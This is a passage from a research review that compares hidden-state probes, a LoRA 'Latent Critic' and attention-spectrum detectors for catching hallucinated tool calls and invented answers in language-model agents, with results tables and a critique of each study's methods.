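The scoring rule may also make the probes look worse at locating errors than they are. Suppose a detector marks every word of "because of storms in Memphis" except "of". It has found 24 of the 28 characters, but the gap splits them into two spans, with overlaps of 0.25 and 0.61. Both are too low to count as matches, so the F1 is 0. One version of the probe labels each token as the beginning, inside or outside of an error, which should discourage such gaps. This version raised the span average only from 31.2 to 33.5, so broken spans may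 not be the main problem. A score based on characters, as in RAGTruth, would show how much of the error the probes found.

Adding hidden states raised the average further, to 35.2. Shelmanov and colleagues found that hidden states made the probe worse in their tests on biographies, and they attribute this to overfitting to particular topics. ToolHACE draws its training and test answers from the same collection, so overfitting to topics may hurt a probe less there.

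Other work suggests that a model's internals can help locate an invention when there are only a few places it could be. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) looked for invented values in the tool call itself, such as a date the model may fill in when a user asks to fly to Sydney without giving one. Their "Latent Critic" is a LoRA adapter on the model that writes the call. It runs during generation, and when the call is complete it outputs "ok", "wrong_tool" or the name of the invented field, such as "ungrounded: date".

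With Qwen3-4B, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.966 for invented values and identified the right field more than 80% of the time. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.782, and 0.616 on a different collection of tools. When false alarms were limited to 1% of sound calls, the critic caught 38.7% of the invented values and the linear probe caught 3.8%.

Most of the critic's performance may come from reading the text well. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data but given only the text, reached 0.915 and caught 28.3% at the same false-alarm rate. On the unfamiliar tools it scored 0.884, against 0.925 for the critic. With a Llama-based model, the two nearly tied on those tools, at 0.630 and 0.649. The adapter also changes the model's hidden states, so it is hard to tell whether the critic amplifies an existing signal or learns to compare the call with the conversation.

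### Detectors that judge the call

The Latent Critic is one of the internal detectors that check the tool call rather than the answer written afterwards. They can't catch the storms in Memphis, because the call for order A-4471 was correct and the model made up the storms later, when it wrote the answer. They could catch a request for the wrong order, which comparing the answer with the tool result would miss.

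In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on last-layer hidden states from three places in a tool call: the start of the function name, the arguments (averaging their hidden states) and the closing bracket. The calls were for tasks such as loan and calorie calculations, and the researchers counted a call as wrong if its function or arguments differed from a reference.

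| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy if it flagged nothing | Wrong calls caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% |

The probe's best accuracy was 86.4%, only about 10 points above the 76% that a detector would get by never raising an alarm. On Qwen-7B, the probe was less accurate than a detector that never raised one. Calling the model three times and checking whether the calls agreed was 94% to 95% accurate on all three models, though it takes several times as much computation. Healy and colleagues report higher recall for their probe than for this agreement check, but they compare the probe's average recall over both classes with the check's recall on wrong calls alone. The probe caught 53% of the wrong calls from GPT-OSS-20B, and the agreement check caught 79%.

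Even these scores may overstate how well the probe works. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B cover 2,411 calls, which is the size of the whole dataset. A 20% test set would have about 480 calls, so the scores may include calls the probe was trained on.

Healy and colleagues count five types of error as wrong calls, including *tool bypass*, in which a model simulates a tool's output without calling the tool. Gurram measured this same failure. It is the only one of the five that produces an answer instead of a call, but all five share one label, so bypass has no separate score. It is also unclear what the probe would read in such a case, since an answer without a call has no function name, arguments or closing bracket.

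### Does the best detector depend on model size?

In a follow-up, Valentin Noël and three of the same researchers compared a hidden-state probe with two detectors that use only attention, on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026).

The attention detectors treat the tokens as points in a network, with attention as the strength of the links between them. For each layer, W holds the link strengths, D holds each token's total, and

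L = D − W

The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, called the Fiedler value, is zero if the network splits into separate pieces and larger if the pieces are well connected. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, had used measures of this kind to catch 86.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong calls with 81.0% precision and no labeled training data. In the follow-up, one detector reads five such measures from every layer, and the other summarizes how they change across layers. The scores are AUROCs:

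| Model | Hidden states | Attention, layer by layer | Attention, summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

Noël and colleagues conclude that the best detector depends on model size. They recommend the layer-by-layer version for models up to 3 billion parameters and from 14 billion upward, and the summarized version at 8 billion. The data don't support so precise a rule. Each test set has only about 110 to 150 calls, and the confidence intervals of the three detectors overlap for every model, except that the summarized detector fails on Phi-4 Mini. Noël and colleagues attribute that failure to grouped-query attention,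 in which several heads share keys and values, but the Llama models in the table also use it and the detector doesn't fail on them.

The paper's control experiment also supports the opposite conclusion. It used three Llama models with the same basic design and limited every detector to eight layers. The layer-by-layer attention detector improved from 0.570 at 1 billion parameters to 0.839 at 8 billion, but the hidden-state probe scored higher at every size (0.886, 0.919 and 0.916, from smallest to largest). For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's score differed by 0.068 between the two experiments, which is more than the gap between the best and worst detectors for that model in the table. Combining attention with hidden states never gave a clear improvement.

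There is stronger evidence that probes work better on larger models. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained linear probes on the last token of each tool call and found that the middle and late layers worked best. The average AUROC was about 0.06 higher for four models with 70 billion parameters than for nine with about 8 billion. These models also differ in their training, so size may not be the only cause. To catch 90% of wrong calls, a probe would falsely flag about 34% of the correct calls from the larger models and 50% to 60% of those from the smaller ones.

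The hardest errors to detect in the study were arguments of the right type with plausible but wrong values, which resemble miscopied values in an answer. Probes for these errors did well on the dataset they were trained on, but their AUROC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75 on another dataset.

Detection is harder still in longer tasks. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tested three models on multi-step office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. When the models were not under attack, the probes scored 0.62 to 0.70, while the average entropy of the call's tokens scored 0.72 to 0.80. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the comparison was uneven because the probe read the hidden state just before the call began, while entropy used the finished call. In Noël and colleagues' single-call tests, by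 contrast, the probes scored around 0.9 and token probabilities were close to chance for most models, so a probe's lead on single calls does not reliably predict how it will do in a longer task.
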